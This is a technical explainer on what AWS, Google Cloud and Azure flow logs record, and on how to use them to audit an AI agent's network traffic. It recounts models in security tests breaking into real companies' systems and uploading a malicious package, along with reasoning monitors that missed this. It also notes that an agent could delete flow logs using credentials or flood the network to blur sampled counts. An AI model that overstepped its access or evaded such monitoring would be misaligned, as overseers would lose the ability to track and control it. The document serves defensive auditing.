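# What cloud VPC flow logs record and omit about workload traffic

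## What is a flow log, and why use one to check an AI agent?

A flow log is a cloud provider's running summary of the traffic in a customer's virtual network. Each entry, called a flow record, gives the addresses at both ends of an exchange, the times, and the number of packets and bytes that passed, but none of the content. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud call the feature VPC Flow Logs, and Microsoft calls its Azure version virtual network flow logs. Customers have to switch it on in all three.

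Engineers use flow logs to find the firewall rule that is blocking a connection or the traffic that is running up the bill. Security staff use them after a break-in, and Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* suggests using them to find out which addresses communicated with each other and when. The same information can help with a newer problem, checking what an AI agent did. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions and then carries them out with software tools. It usually keeps its own log of tool calls and messages. A flow log provides a second record of some of the same events, one that the agent's software doesn't write.

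### From packets to flows

A virtual private cloud, or VPC, is a private network that a customer sets up in software inside the provider's data centres. Azure calls it a "virtual network". The customer divides it into subnets, each with its own range of addresses, and puts machines in them. A machine connects to the network through a network interface, a virtual network card with a private address such as 10.0.1.5. According to AWS's *Flow logs basics*, a customer can log a single interface, a subnet or a whole VPC, and a log on a subnet or VPC covers every interface inside it.

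Data crosses the network in packets, which rarely exceed 1,500 bytes on the public internet. Each packet consists of headers followed by a payload, which is the content itself. The headers give the source and destination addresses, along with two port numbers that distinguish the many conversations one machine may have at once. Servers listen on conventional ports, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic and 22 for SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine. The client's operating system picks a temporary port number for its own end. The headers also name a protocol, usually either TCP, which delivers data in order and resends whatever is lost, or UDP, which does neither.

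A flow is a set of packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol, which together are called the five-tuple. The provider adds up a flow's packets over a limited period, called the aggregation interval, and stores the totals in a flow record. The record is much like an itemised phone bill, which lists numbers, times and durations but not what was said.

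### One record, field by field

AWS has the plainest format of the three. By default, a record is one line of text with fourteen values in a fixed order, separated by spaces. AWS's *Flow log record examples* includes a record for an SSH connection, ending in "20 4249 1418530010 1418530070 ACCEPT OK". The table below shows the whole record from left to right, with definitions from AWS's *Flow log records*.

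| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 2 | Version of the record format; the default format is always 2 |
| account-id | 123456789010 | The AWS account that owns the network interface |
| interface-id | eni-1235b8ca123456789 | The network interface whose traffic this record describes |
| srcaddr | 172.31.16.139 | Source address |
| dstaddr | 172.31.16.21 | Destination address, in this case the interface's own private address |
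| srcport | 20641 | Source port, a temporary number at the client's end |
| dstport | 22 | Destination port, the conventional one for SSH |
| protocol | 6 | The registered number for TCP (UDP is 17) |
| packets | 20 | Packets in the flow during the interval |
| bytes | 4249 | Bytes in the flow during the interval |
| start | 1418530010 | Time of the first packet in the interval, in seconds since the start of 1970: 04:06:50 UTC on 14 December 2014 |
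| end | 1418530070 | Time of the last packet in the interval: 04:07:50 |
| action | ACCEPT | The traffic got through; REJECT marks traffic that the customer's firewall rules blocked, or packets that arrived after the connection had closed |
| log-status | OK | Logging worked normally; NODATA means no traffic in the interval, SKIPDATA means that AWS skipped some records |

Within a minute, the machine at 172.31.16.139 sent 20 packets, totaling 4,249 bytes, to the SSH port of the machine at 172.31.16.21. These totals exclude the replies. AWS treats each direction as a separate flow, so the return traffic has its own record, with the source and destination addresses and ports swapped.

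ACCEPT in this line means only that the firewall rules let the packets through, so a failed login would also be logged as ACCEPT. The label "SSH" is inferred from port 22, which any program can listen on. The average packet here is about 212 bytes, which would fit typing commands better than copying a large file, but the record doesn't include the user's name or any commands.

### What an agent looks like from the network

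An agent works in a loop. Its software sends text to a language model, often over the internet to the model company's API (the address programs use to reach the model). The model's answer may include a request to use a tool, such as a shell command, a piece of code or a web browser. If it does, the software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model.

A flow log preserves almost none of this structure. It records a series of connections from one private address. Many go to the model's API on port 443, mixed in with connections that the tools opened, perhaps to a code repository, a database or a website. Operating system updates and traffic from anything else on the machine leave through the same interface, and none of the fourteen default fields identifies the program that opened a connection.

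Agents that run on a provider's hosting service can look much the same. AWS has such a service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* describes how the service creates network interfaces in the customer's VPC, each with a private address, through which the agent, its code interpreter and its browser reach the network. (Several agents may share one interface, which makes it harder to tell whose traffic is whose.)

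Suppose an agent on a cloud machine uploads a 12 MB file to an outside server over a single encrypted connection that lasts 40 seconds, from 12:03:10 to 12:03:50. In one of AWS's published records, a bulk transfer of 23,294,588 bytes took 15,774 packets, or about 1,477 bytes each. About 40 to 50 of those bytes are headers, which leaves around 1,430 for content, so a file of 12 million bytes fills about 8,400 packets. The encryption setup and any packets that TCP has to resend add a few more, bringing the total to roughly 8,500, or a little over 200 packets a second.

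The agent's own log of this upload, if it is complete, contains the command, the file name, the server name and perhaps a message that the transfer succeeded. The flow log contains neither name, but it can show an address, port 443, timestamps and a count of about 12.5 million bytes, including headers.

### A record from outside the machine

That may seem a poor trade. The case for flow logs rests on where the provider makes them.

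The agent's own log is written by the agent's software and is often stored on the same machine where the agent runs its commands. An agent or intruder with administrator rights on that machine can alter or delete the log. The log can also be incomplete without any tampering. If the agent downloads and runs a script, the log will show that the script ran, but it may not show which servers the script contacted. Those connections still have to leave through the network interface.

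The provider collects flow records on its own side of that interface. AWS's *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs* says the collection happens "outside of the path of your network traffic". AWS says this to reassure customers that logging will not slow them down, but the separation is also useful for evidence. On its Nitro servers, AWS runs networking on dedicated cards, physically separate from the main board that runs customers' programs. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, these cards control all access to the outside network even when a customer's software has the main board to itself. That description does not mention flow logs, so it does not show which component counts the traffic. It does show that full control of the virtual machine gives no control over the equipment its packets pass through.

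Azure and Google Cloud have similar arrangements. According to Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs*, the Azure platform collects the logs without affecting the customer's resources. Google Cloud samples packets at a rate that varies with the load on the physical host, which suggests that the sampling happens on the host, outside the customer's virtual machine.

A set of incidents from 2026 suggests why a second account could be useful. In July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that some of these models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. To find the affected runs, Anthropic searched the transcripts, which are the agents' own logs. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access,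 one of which contained a fourth incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and began by looking for traces such as public IP addresses in the text.

In a test environment inside a VPC with flow logging on, a more direct way to find out which runs reached the internet is to list the accepted flows to outside addresses, which should be few. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that security tests run by default with a single outside connection, to the model's API, and that evaluators monitor network activity as well as the model's thinking and actions.

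By Anthropic's account, the models in these incidents never tried to hide what they had done. The difficulty lay partly in searching so much text and partly in interpreting it. When Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read the model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. A packet count contains no reasoning, so it can't mislead a monitor in this way. But it also wouldn't have shown that the model's activity was harmful. In that incident the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and in a flow log a malicious upload looks like any other upload of the same size.

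A flow log is independent of the machine but not of the cloud account, so it is a check on an agent only while the agent lacks permission to control the logging. AWS explains that the account holder creates the flow log, chooses whether it covers accepted traffic, rejected traffic or both, and can delete it. Anyone with the same permissions can do the same, including an agent that has obtained suitable credentials. An agent could plausibly obtain them, because cloud machines routinely hold temporary credentials that let their programs use other cloud services.

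### "The source of truth"?

The providers make very different claims about how much flow logs capture. Microsoft calls them "the source of truth for all network activity" in a customer's cloud environment. AWS's *Flow log limitations* says "Flow logs do not capture all IP traffic" and lists exceptions, including the host name lookups a machine makes through Amazon's own DNS server. Google Cloud captures only some packets and estimates what it missed.

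These are separate products, so Microsoft and AWS could both be right. But Microsoft's phrase comes from a passage on why customers should want flow logs. Elsewhere on the same page, Microsoft describes the coverage more narrowly, as traffic through "all supported workloads", so some workloads may not be covered.

AWS's advice on what to use the logs for varies. The AWS guide to hosting agents recommends turning them on "for auditing and monitoring" and reviewing them regularly for unexpected traffic. An AWS support article, *How do I monitor traffic in my VPC with flow logs?*, says the logs do not update in real time and calls it best practice to use them "for analysis and troubleshooting only". The delay matters much less to an auditor, who reviews the logs afterwards, than to someone trying to stop an agent while it is acting.

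An auditor needs a more complete log than an engineer who is troubleshooting. The engineer only has to find the record that explains a fault, so gaps elsewhere do no harm. The auditor often wants to argue from a missing record, for example that the agent uploaded nothing at 12:03 because the log shows no upload then. That argument works only if the upload's 8,500 packets would certainly have been recorded, under an address that can be traced to the agent, and with times and byte counts accurate enough for someone to recognise the transfer.

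## What does an AWS flow record contain?

In AWS's default format, the 12 MB upload appears as two lines. The records below are made up and use addresses from AWS's examples. The agent's machine is 10.0.1.5, and the outside server is 203.0.113.5.

```
2 123456789010 eni-1111aaaa2222bbbb3 10.0.1.5 203.0.113.5 49312 443 6 8500 12500000 1796126590 1796126630 ACCEPT OK
2 123456789010 eni-1111aaaa2222bbbb3 203.0.113.5 10.0.1.5 443 49312 6 4250 230000 1796126590 1796126630 ACCEPT OK
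```

Between 12:03:10 and 12:03:50 on 1 December 2026, the machine sent 8,500 packets, totalling 12.5 million bytes, to port 443 on the server. The server returned 230,000 bytes, nearly all in short acknowledgements. The example assumes that the server acknowledges every second packet and that the whole upload fell within one aggregation interval. If the upload had spanned two intervals, each line would become two.

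The packet count depends on the route. The 1,500-byte limit applies to traffic through an internet gateway, which connects the VPC to the internet. Machines inside a VPC can exchange packets of up to 9,001 bytes, according to AWS's *Network maximum transmission unit (MTU) for your EC2 instance*. Sending the same file to another machine in the VPC could take as few as 1,350 packets, so the byte count is a better guide to a file's size.

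These two lines come from a log on the machine's own interface, and they don't state which side opened the connection. If the machine shares a gateway with others and the only log is at the gateway, the default format may have no line that pairs the machine with the server. A custom format records both the pairing and which side opened the connection.

### Choosing the fields

With a custom format, the customer chooses the fields in each record and their order. AWS now offers 54 fields and labels each with the format version that introduced it.

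| Version | Fields | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The fourteen default fields | Five-tuple, counts, times, ACCEPT or REJECT |
| 3 | `vpc-id`, `subnet-id`, `instance-id`, `type`, `tcp-flags`, `pkt-srcaddr`, `pkt-dstaddr` | The machine and its place in the network, how a TCP connection began and ended, and the addresses in the packets themselves |
| 4 | `region`, `az-id`, `sublocation-type`, `sublocation-id` | Location |
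| 5 | `flow-direction`, `traffic-path`, `pkt-src-aws-service`, `pkt-dst-aws-service` | Direction, the way out of the network, and any AWS service at either end |
| 7 | Ten fields beginning with `ecs-` | The container, for customers of AWS's container service |
| 8 | `reject-reason` | Why AWS blocked the traffic, in two special cases |
| 9 | `resource-id` | The regional NAT gateway that handled the traffic |
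| 10 | `encryption-status` | Whether AWS considers the traffic encrypted |
| 11 | Six tag fields, `interface-type` and five fields beginning with `next-hop-` | The customer's own labels and the next interface along the path |

AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026) announced the version 11 fields in June 2026. The list has no version 6, probably because AWS used that number for its separate flow logs for transit gateways, which connect VPCs. The number at the start of a record is the highest version among the chosen fields, so a record marked 5 may contain only one version 5 field.

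None of the 54 fields is for a host name, a web address, a file name or the program that opened the connection.

Some fields are also less reliable than others. AWS warns that metadata fields that don't come directly from the packet header are "best effort approximations" and may be missing or wrong. It doesn't label these fields, but its definitions make most of them easy to identify. The ports, protocol number, TCP flags and two `pkt-` addresses come from headers. AWS has to work out the machine's ID, its subnet, the service names, the traffic path, the encryption status and the tags from what it knows about its own network. A dash means that a value doesn't apply or that AWS couldn't compute it.

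`srcaddr` and `dstaddr` fall between the two groups. AWS normally records the logged interface's own private address for its end of the connection, even if the packet contained a different one. AWS gives the example of a machine that sends packets from an address its interface doesn't have, which can happen when containers on the machine have their own addresses. `srcaddr` then contains the interface's primary address, and `pkt-srcaddr` contains the address in the packet.

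A customer has to choose the fields in advance, because AWS doesn't allow changes to a flow log's format after its creation. Someone who discovers after an incident that the log lacks `tcp-flags` can create a new log with that field, but it will cover only later traffic. AWS's *Learn From Your VPC Flow Logs With Additional Meta-Data*, which announced the version 3 fields, says that the restriction avoids breaking customers' scripts and that the extra fields cost nothing beyond their storage. The old log can keep running until the new one works, since a resource can have up to 250 flow logs.

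### Direction and path

The `flow-direction` field is `ingress` for packets that arrive at the logged interface and `egress` for packets that leave it. AWS publishes a pair of records in which a machine calls S3, Amazon's file storage service. The egress record has 7 packets and 471 bytes, and the ingress record has 14 packets and 15,044 bytes. Most of the data was coming in, which fits a small download.

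An egress record doesn't mean that the machine started the exchange. A web server's replies are egress too, and they usually outweigh the requests.

For egress traffic, `traffic-path` adds a number for the way out:

| Value | Route |
|---|---|
| 1 | Through another resource in the same VPC, including network interfaces that AWS manages |
| 2 | Through an internet gateway or a gateway endpoint (a private route to certain AWS services) |
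| 3 | Through a virtual private gateway, which leads to the customer's own offices or data centres |
| 4, 5 | Through a direct link to another VPC, in the same region (4) or a different one (5) |
| 6 | Through one of AWS's smaller outlying sites |
| 7 | Through a gateway endpoint |
| 8 | Through an internet gateway |

Filtering on 8 finds an agent's internet traffic if its machine has a public address, as in the S3 example. But when a machine goes out through a NAT gateway with an interface in the same VPC, its own record should, by these definitions, have the value 1. The 8 would appear only in the gateway's record, under the gateway's address.

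### Addresses at a NAT gateway

A NAT gateway lets machines with only private addresses use the internet. It replaces the machine's address with its own, forwards the packet, and reverses the substitution when a reply arrives. The older kind, which AWS calls "zonal", works in one Availability Zone (a group of data centres within an AWS region) and has its own network interface. In November 2025 AWS introduced regional NAT gateways, which extend automatically to every zone where the customer has machines.

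AWS publishes example records for both kinds of gateway. The table shows the outbound half of each example, with names in place of the addresses. The machine is 10.0.1.5 and the server is 203.0.113.5. The zonal gateway appears under its private address, 10.0.0.220, and the regional gateway under its public address, 107.22.182.139. The replies have the same addresses with source and destination swapped.

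| Where logged | Stage | `srcaddr` | `dstaddr` | `pkt-srcaddr` | `pkt-dstaddr` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's interface | Leaving the machine | Machine | Server | Machine | Server |
| Zonal gateway | Arriving from the machine | Machine | Gateway (private) | Machine | Server |
| Zonal gateway | Leaving for the server | Gateway (private) | Server | Gateway (private) | Server |
| Regional gateway | Arriving from the machine | Machine | Server | Machine | Server |
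| Regional gateway | Leaving for the server | Gateway (public) | Server | Gateway (public) | Server |

At a zonal gateway, the default format never puts the machine and the server in the same record. One record covers traffic from the machine to the gateway at 10.0.0.220, and another covers traffic from the gateway to the server. An auditor could try to pair them by time and size, which might work for a single 12 MB upload at a quiet moment but not for hundreds of short calls from twenty machines. Adding `pkt-dstaddr` puts both the machine's address (10.0.1.5) and the server's (203.0.113.5) in the record for traffic arriving at the gateway from the machine.

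In a regional gateway's record of traffic arriving from the machine, `dstaddr` contains the final destination, so the default address fields are enough. But `instance-id`, `interface-id` and `subnet-id` each contain only a dash, so the private address is the only link to the machine.

The simplest remedy for either kind is to log the machine's own interface, where even the default format pairs machine and server.

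The two kinds of gateway also differ in which of their own addresses appear in the records. A regional gateway's records include its public address, such as 107.22.182.139. The outside server's operator sees the same address, so an auditor can match the records against the server's logs directly. A zonal gateway's records contain the private address 10.0.0.220 instead, so the auditor has to look up which public address the gateway had at the time.

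### Who opened the connection?

To open a TCP connection, one computer sends a packet with a flag called SYN. The other replies with SYN and a second flag, ACK, for "acknowledged", and the first confirms with an ACK. When either side has finished sending data, it sends a FIN. An RST ends the connection abruptly.

`tcp-flags` combines these into one number, called a bitmask. Each flag has a value (FIN is 1, SYN is 2, RST is 4 and ACK is 16), and the field contains the sum of the values for the flags that AWS saw in that direction during the interval. Each flag is counted only once, so the number doesn't show how often the flags occurred or in what order.

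| Value | Made up of | What the sender did in this interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | SYN | Asked to open the connection |
| 18 | SYN + ACK | Agreed to a request to open it |
| 3 | SYN + FIN | Asked to open it, and later finished sending |
| 19 | SYN + ACK + FIN | Agreed to open it, and later finished sending |

AWS reports the ACK flag only when it accompanies a SYN, which it says reduces noise. The rule also makes it possible to tell which side opened the connection and which answered. After the opening exchange, almost every packet in both directions has the ACK flag, so if AWS counted them all, both sides would reach 18.

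In a short connection, the record with a tcp-flags value of 2 or 3 comes from the side that opened it. A longer connection can span several records, as in AWS's example of a client connecting to port 5001 on a server. The client's record for the first interval has the value 2 and about 100,000 bytes. Its next record has the value 1, for FIN alone, and over 23 million bytes. More than 99 percent of the client's data is therefore in a record that doesn't show who opened the connection, and the auditor has to go back to the earlier one. Records from the middle of a long connection usually have the value 0.

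Which side opened the connection matters because it distinguishes a file that the agent's machine sent from one that somebody else fetched. If 12.5 million bytes left through a connection that the machine opened, a program on that machine started the exchange. If someone outside opened the connection, they probably logged in or used a service on the machine to download the file.

A record with the value 2 and no matching 18 from the other side usually means that the attempt went unanswered.

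UDP has no such flags, so the ports are the main clue. The side with a temporary port, such as 53218, is normally the client, and the side with a conventional port, such as 53, is normally the server. According to AWS's *I'm seeing inbound traffic in the VPC flow logs*, ping has neither flags nor ports, so its records don't show which side started the exchange.

### ACCEPT and REJECT

AWS has two kinds of firewall rules, and `action` reflects both. A security group applies to a network interface and is stateful, meaning it tracks connections and automatically allows replies to permitted traffic. A network access control list (network ACL) applies to a subnet and is stateless, so it checks traffic in each direction against its rules separately.

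AWS illustrates the difference with a ping, a small message that asks another computer to answer. A home computer at 203.0.113.12 pings a machine in the VPC. The security group allows incoming pings but has no rule to let them out, and the network ACL allows them in but blocks them on the way out. The log has two records, with these main fields:

| Message | `srcaddr` | `dstaddr` | `packets` | `bytes` | `action` |
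|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | 203.0.113.12 | 172.31.16.139 | 4 | 336 | ACCEPT |
| Answer | 172.31.16.139 | 203.0.113.12 | 4 | 336 | REJECT |

The log marks the four pings ACCEPT because they reached the machine. It marks the replies REJECT because the network ACL blocked them, although the security group would have let them out because they were replies. If the security group had blocked the incoming pings, the log would contain a single REJECT record, since the machine would have had nothing to reply to.

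So a REJECT record can have a full packet and byte count for data that never arrived. Someone adding up what an agent sent out should leave those records out of the total, but they are still evidence of an attempt. (The example also shows how AWS counts bytes. At 336 bytes for four packets, each is 84 bytes, the size of a standard Linux ping including its headers.)

ACCEPT reflects only the firewall rules, so it can appear on traffic that another device then drops. AWS wrote its support article for customers alarmed that their NAT gateway seemed to have accepted traffic from unknown sources on the internet, but the gateway had dropped the packets.

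Traffic can also continue to appear as ACCEPT after the rule that allowed it is deleted. If an administrator deletes the security group rule that permits the upload while it is in progress, the rest of the upload should still appear as ACCEPT. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, security groups always track connections through a NAT gateway, and they continue to allow packets on a tracked connection until it times out. Blocking the traffic in the network ACL would stop it immediately.

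For most blocked traffic, `reject-reason` is only a dash. It is `BPA` when the cause is VPC Block Public Access, a setting that closes a VPC to the internet. It can also be `EC`, which presumably refers to encryption controls. AWS omits the byte count from Block Public Access records, so they can show that an agent tried to reach the internet but not how much data it tried to send.

### Labels for services and encryption

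When a public address in the packet belongs to AWS, `pkt-src-aws-service` or `pkt-dst-aws-service` contains a name for the address range, such as S3, DYNAMODB or EC2. If ranges overlap, the field contains only one of the possible names.

These names help sort an agent's traffic, but they don't show who owns the data or the machine at the other end. Traffic from an agent copying files to a stranger's S3 storage gets the same label as traffic from an agent saving them to its owner's. AWS rents out virtual machines through EC2, so the EC2 label covers addresses used by many customers.

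The `encryption-status` field works only if the customer has turned on VPC encryption controls, a feature AWS launched in November 2025. The value 0 means the traffic was unencrypted, 1 means AWS's Nitro hardware encrypted it, 2 means the application did, and 3 means both did.

AWS's *Introducing VPC encryption controls* describes a demonstration with three machines. One served a web page without encryption, and the other two requested it repeatedly. The flow records had the value 1 for the client with hardware encryption and 0 for the client without it. Both clients fetched the same unencrypted page, so the 1 described only the protection that the hardware added between that client and the server.

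The value 2 can be based on an assumption. AWS's *Enforce VPC encryption in transit* explains that, for traffic to AWS services through an endpoint inside the VPC, AWS doesn't look at packet data and instead counts traffic to port 443 as encrypted by the application. This is usually safe, because services expect encrypted connections on that port, but the field then adds little to what `dstport` already shows. For some other services, AWS relies on the service's own configuration.

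AWS counts only traffic to such endpoints as encrypted by the application. The running example's upload goes to an outside server, so by AWS's definition it can't have a value of 2 or 3, even though the connection is encrypted. AWS's *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls* confirms that once traffic leaves the VPC, its encryption depends on the application.

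### The upload with a custom format

The upload produces six records if the agent's machine reaches the internet through a zonal NAT gateway and the customer logs the whole VPC with a custom format. The values below are made up, including the new port number that the gateway assigns.

| Where logged | `flow-direction` | `srcaddr` and port | `dstaddr` and port | `pkt-dstaddr` | `bytes` | `tcp-flags` | `traffic-path` |
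|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's machine | egress | 10.0.1.5, 49312 | 203.0.113.5, 443 | 203.0.113.5 | 12,500,000 | 3 | 1 |
| NAT gateway | ingress | 10.0.1.5, 49312 | 10.0.0.220, 443 | 203.0.113.5 | 12,500,000 | 3 | - |
| NAT gateway | egress | 10.0.0.220, 31007 | 203.0.113.5, 443 | 203.0.113.5 | 12,500,000 | 3 | 8 |
| NAT gateway | ingress | 203.0.113.5, 443 | 10.0.0.220, 31007 | 10.0.0.220 | 230,000 | 19 | - |
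| NAT gateway | egress | 10.0.0.220, 443 | 10.0.1.5, 49312 | 10.0.1.5 | 230,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Agent's machine | ingress | 203.0.113.5, 443 | 10.0.1.5, 49312 | 10.0.1.5 | 230,000 | 19 | - |

The 3 in the outbound records shows that the agent's machine opened the connection and finished sending within the interval, and the 19 in the replies shows that the server answered.

Three of the six records have 203.0.113.5 as the packet's destination, and each counts the same 12.5 million bytes. A query that adds up all traffic to that address would return 37.5 million bytes. An auditor who compares that total with the agent's own log of a 12 MB upload might wrongly conclude that the agent sent another 25 MB without logging it. To measure what one machine sent, the query should count only the egress records from that machine's interface.

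## What does a Google Cloud flow record contain, and how far off are its counts?

On Google Cloud, the record of the 12 MB upload might look like this. The values are made up, and the example assumes a one-minute aggregation interval so that the whole upload fits in one record.

```
connection:    src_ip 10.0.1.5, src_port 49312, dest_ip 203.0.113.5, dest_port 443, protocol 6
reporter:      SRC
bytes_sent:    11610000
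packets_sent:  8225
start_time:    2026-12-01T12:03:10.093Z
end_time:      2026-12-01T12:03:49.961Z
rtt_msec:      38
```

The machine actually sent about 8,500 packets, containing slightly more than 12 million bytes of content. In this example, Google Cloud sampled about 660 of those packets and scaled up, and the result was 3 percent too low. If the agent repeated the upload, the next record might be 5 percent too high.

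### The base fields

Every record has base fields, and the customer can add or leave out metadata fields. Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records* defines the main base fields as follows.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `connection` | The five-tuple |
| `reporter` | The end that reported the flow: `SRC` for the sending machine, `DEST` for the receiving one |
| `bytes_sent` | Estimated bytes of payload sent from source to destination |
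| `packets_sent` | Estimated packets sent from source to destination |
| `start_time`, `end_time` | Times of the first and last packets that Google Cloud observed in the interval |
| `rtt_msec`, `round_trip_time` | Time between sending data and receiving an acknowledgement, in milliseconds; for ordinary traffic, TCP only |

Five more base fields appear only in records of dropped traffic.

AWS's byte count includes packet headers, and Google Cloud's doesn't. The upload that AWS would log as 12.5 million bytes should therefore come out near 12.0 million on Google Cloud, which is closer to the size of the file. The difference is much larger in the other direction. On AWS, the server's 4,250 replies added up to 230,000 bytes, but Google Cloud counts an acknowledgement with no payload as zero bytes. Only the encryption setup and the server's final response would remain, perhaps a few thousand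 bytes. (Falcon, a protocol for high-performance computing, is an exception. The sender's record of Falcon traffic includes headers, and the receiver's doesn't.)

The agent's machine reports both directions of the upload because the outside server has no Google Cloud log. When two machines in the same VPC exchange traffic, both report it. In an example from Google Cloud's *About traffic flows*, a 1,224-byte request and a 5,342-byte reply produce four records if both machines are in logged subnets. A query that adds up all four counts the traffic twice, so it should keep only the records from one end.

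The two machines in that example report identical numbers, but real pairs will often disagree because each machine's host takes its own sample. Double counting can also occur because, according to Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Flow Logs*, a subnet can have several logging configurations, and the log may contain duplicates if they overlap.

Google Cloud's records show which way packets travelled but not which side opened the connection, and they have no counterpart to AWS's `tcp-flags`. The port numbers are therefore the main clue to who opened it, as with UDP on AWS. According to Google Cloud's *VPC release notes*, VPC Flow Logs gained optional TCP connection logging on 7 October 2026. This provides better evidence by capturing outbound connection attempts and acknowledged inbound connections. An auditor who expects to need it should have the option turned on beforehand.

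### The metadata fields

Metadata fields add names and places to the addresses. The ones most useful for following an agent are these:

| Field | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `src_instance`, `dest_instance` | The virtual machine's name, project, region and zone |
| `src_vpc`, `dest_vpc` | The network and subnet |
| `src_location`, `dest_location` | For an outside address, its country, region and city, and the number of the network it belongs to |
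| `internet_routing_details` | The networks on the way to an outside address, for outgoing traffic only |
| `src_google_service`, `dest_google_service` | The Google service at that end, such as `pubsub.googleapis.com`, and how the machine reached it |
| `src_serverless_details`, `dest_serverless_details` | The name of the Cloud Run resource, for programs that run without a machine of the customer's own |

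There are also labels for Kubernetes pods, the units in which many companies run their containers, but they are usually missing from internet traffic.

For the upload, `dest_location` could help identify the company that runs the network around 203.0.113.5, but it wouldn't identify the customer who rents the server there.

In October 2026 Google Cloud added three fields for Cloud NAT, its version of a NAT gateway: `connection.nat_ip`, `connection.nat_port` and `nat_gateway_details`. Judging by their names, they give the address and port from which traffic reaches the outside server. If so, a single record can link the agent's private address, the NAT's public address and the server. On AWS, an auditor with a zonal gateway needs both a custom log format and a separate look-up to make the same link.

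Google Cloud warns that metadata values are approximations that "might be missing or incorrect", because they don't come from the path the packets took. The service name may be missing when a request takes longer than 60 seconds, and if a machine uses the same five-tuple to reach several services, the record names one of them at random.

The same page labels `bytes_sent` and `packets_sent` as estimates, so its description of the base fields as coming directly from packet headers can't be true of those two. The description is fair for the addresses and ports.

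Whether a flow record includes metadata depends on how the customer turned on logging. The Network Management API, which Google Cloud recommends, includes all metadata by default. With the Compute Engine API, the web console includes it, but a command run without further options leaves it out. Records include the addresses either way, so an auditor can still identify the machine if someone kept a list of which machine had which address.

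### From packets to a log entry

Google Cloud describes the process in this order:

1. Primary sampling. Google Cloud picks packets at a rate that it sets itself.
2. Filtering. If the customer has written a filter, Google Cloud discards whatever doesn't match.
3. Aggregation. It adds up the sampled packets of each five-tuple over the aggregation interval, which is five seconds unless the customer changes it.
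4. Secondary sampling. It keeps a share of the resulting entries and throws away the rest.
5. Metadata. It removes the annotations the customer doesn't want.
6. Storage. It writes the entries to Cloud Logging, its log service.

The primary sampling rate depends on how much traffic the physical host is handling at the time. According to Google Cloud, a quiet host might sample every packet and a host with massive traffic only one in 1,000. A host can run machines for several customers, so another customer's heavy traffic could make an auditor's records less accurate. The agent's own traffic also affects the rate, so an agent could in principle flood the network to make the record of an upload less accurate, although the flood would be hard to miss in the same log.

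Filters reduce costs but can lose evidence. A filter that keeps only records where `src_instance.vm_name` is "agent-1" would presumably discard any record missing that name, and Google Cloud says names can be missing. Filtering on the source address avoids this problem. Customers can't keep only large transfers, because filters don't work on `bytes_sent` or `packets_sent`.

The default secondary sampling rate keeps 50 percent of entries for configurations made with the Compute Engine API and 100 percent for those made with the Network Management API.

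To make up for the packets it didn't see, Google Cloud divides the number it did see by the effective rate:

```
effective rate = primary rate × secondary rate
```

If the primary sampling rate is 10 percent and the secondary rate is 50 percent, the effective rate is 5 percent, so five sampled packets give an estimate of 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 packets.

### How large is the error?

In December 2025, Google Cloud published a paper by Ephi Sachs and Danny Raz on how accurate these estimates are. It gives two approximate formulas for the error, at 95 percent confidence:

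```
error in packets (%) ≈ 196 × √(1/c)
error in bytes (%)   ≈ 196 × √((CV² + 1)/c)
```

Here c is the number of sampled packets, and CV is the coefficient of variation of the packet sizes, meaning their standard deviation divided by their average. (Text copied out of the PDF loses the square-root sign, which makes the error look far too small.)

The formula for packets comes from random variation in sampling. If Google Cloud samples about c packets from a flow, that number varies by roughly √c from one run to the next, or 1/√c of the total. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a range that covers 95 percent of runs, and multiplying by 100 turns it into a percentage. Google Cloud would need four times as many samples to halve the error.

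The formula works best when the sampling rate is low. If a host samples every packet, the count should be exact, but the formula would still give an error of 2 percent for 8,500 packets.

The paper also has a table of accuracy, which is 100 percent minus the error:

| Packets in the log | Median host | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93 | 81 | 66 | 46 |
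| 100,000 | 97 | 94 | 89 | 83 |
| 1 million | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| 10 million | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| 100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The columns rank Google Cloud's physical hosts by their primary sampling rate, with lower rates further to the right. Half of all hosts have a rate at least as high as that of the median column, and only one in 1,000 has a rate lower than that of the last column. The figures date from April 2025 and assume a secondary rate of 100 percent. Google Cloud says they are examples and not a guarantee of service.

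The paper's summary states that adding up millions of packets ensures more than 99 percent accuracy, but its table lists only 98 percent for 10 million packets at the 99.9th percentile.

### What the table implies for one upload

The paper doesn't list the primary sampling rates behind the table, but they can be calculated from the packet formula. On the median host, 10,000 packets have an error of 7 percent, so √c is 196 ÷ 7 = 28 and c is 784. Sampling 784 packets out of 10,000 is a rate of about 8 percent. The next table repeats this calculation for each column and applies the result to the upload's 8,500 packets.

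| Host | Implied primary rate | Packets sampled from the upload | Error | Likely estimates for 12 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | about 8% | 666 | 8% | 11.1 to 12.9 MB |
| 90th percentile | 1.1% | 90 | 21% | 9.5 to 14.5 MB |
| 99th percentile | 0.33% | 28 | 37% | 7.6 to 16.4 MB |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.13% | 11 | 59% | 5 to 19 MB |

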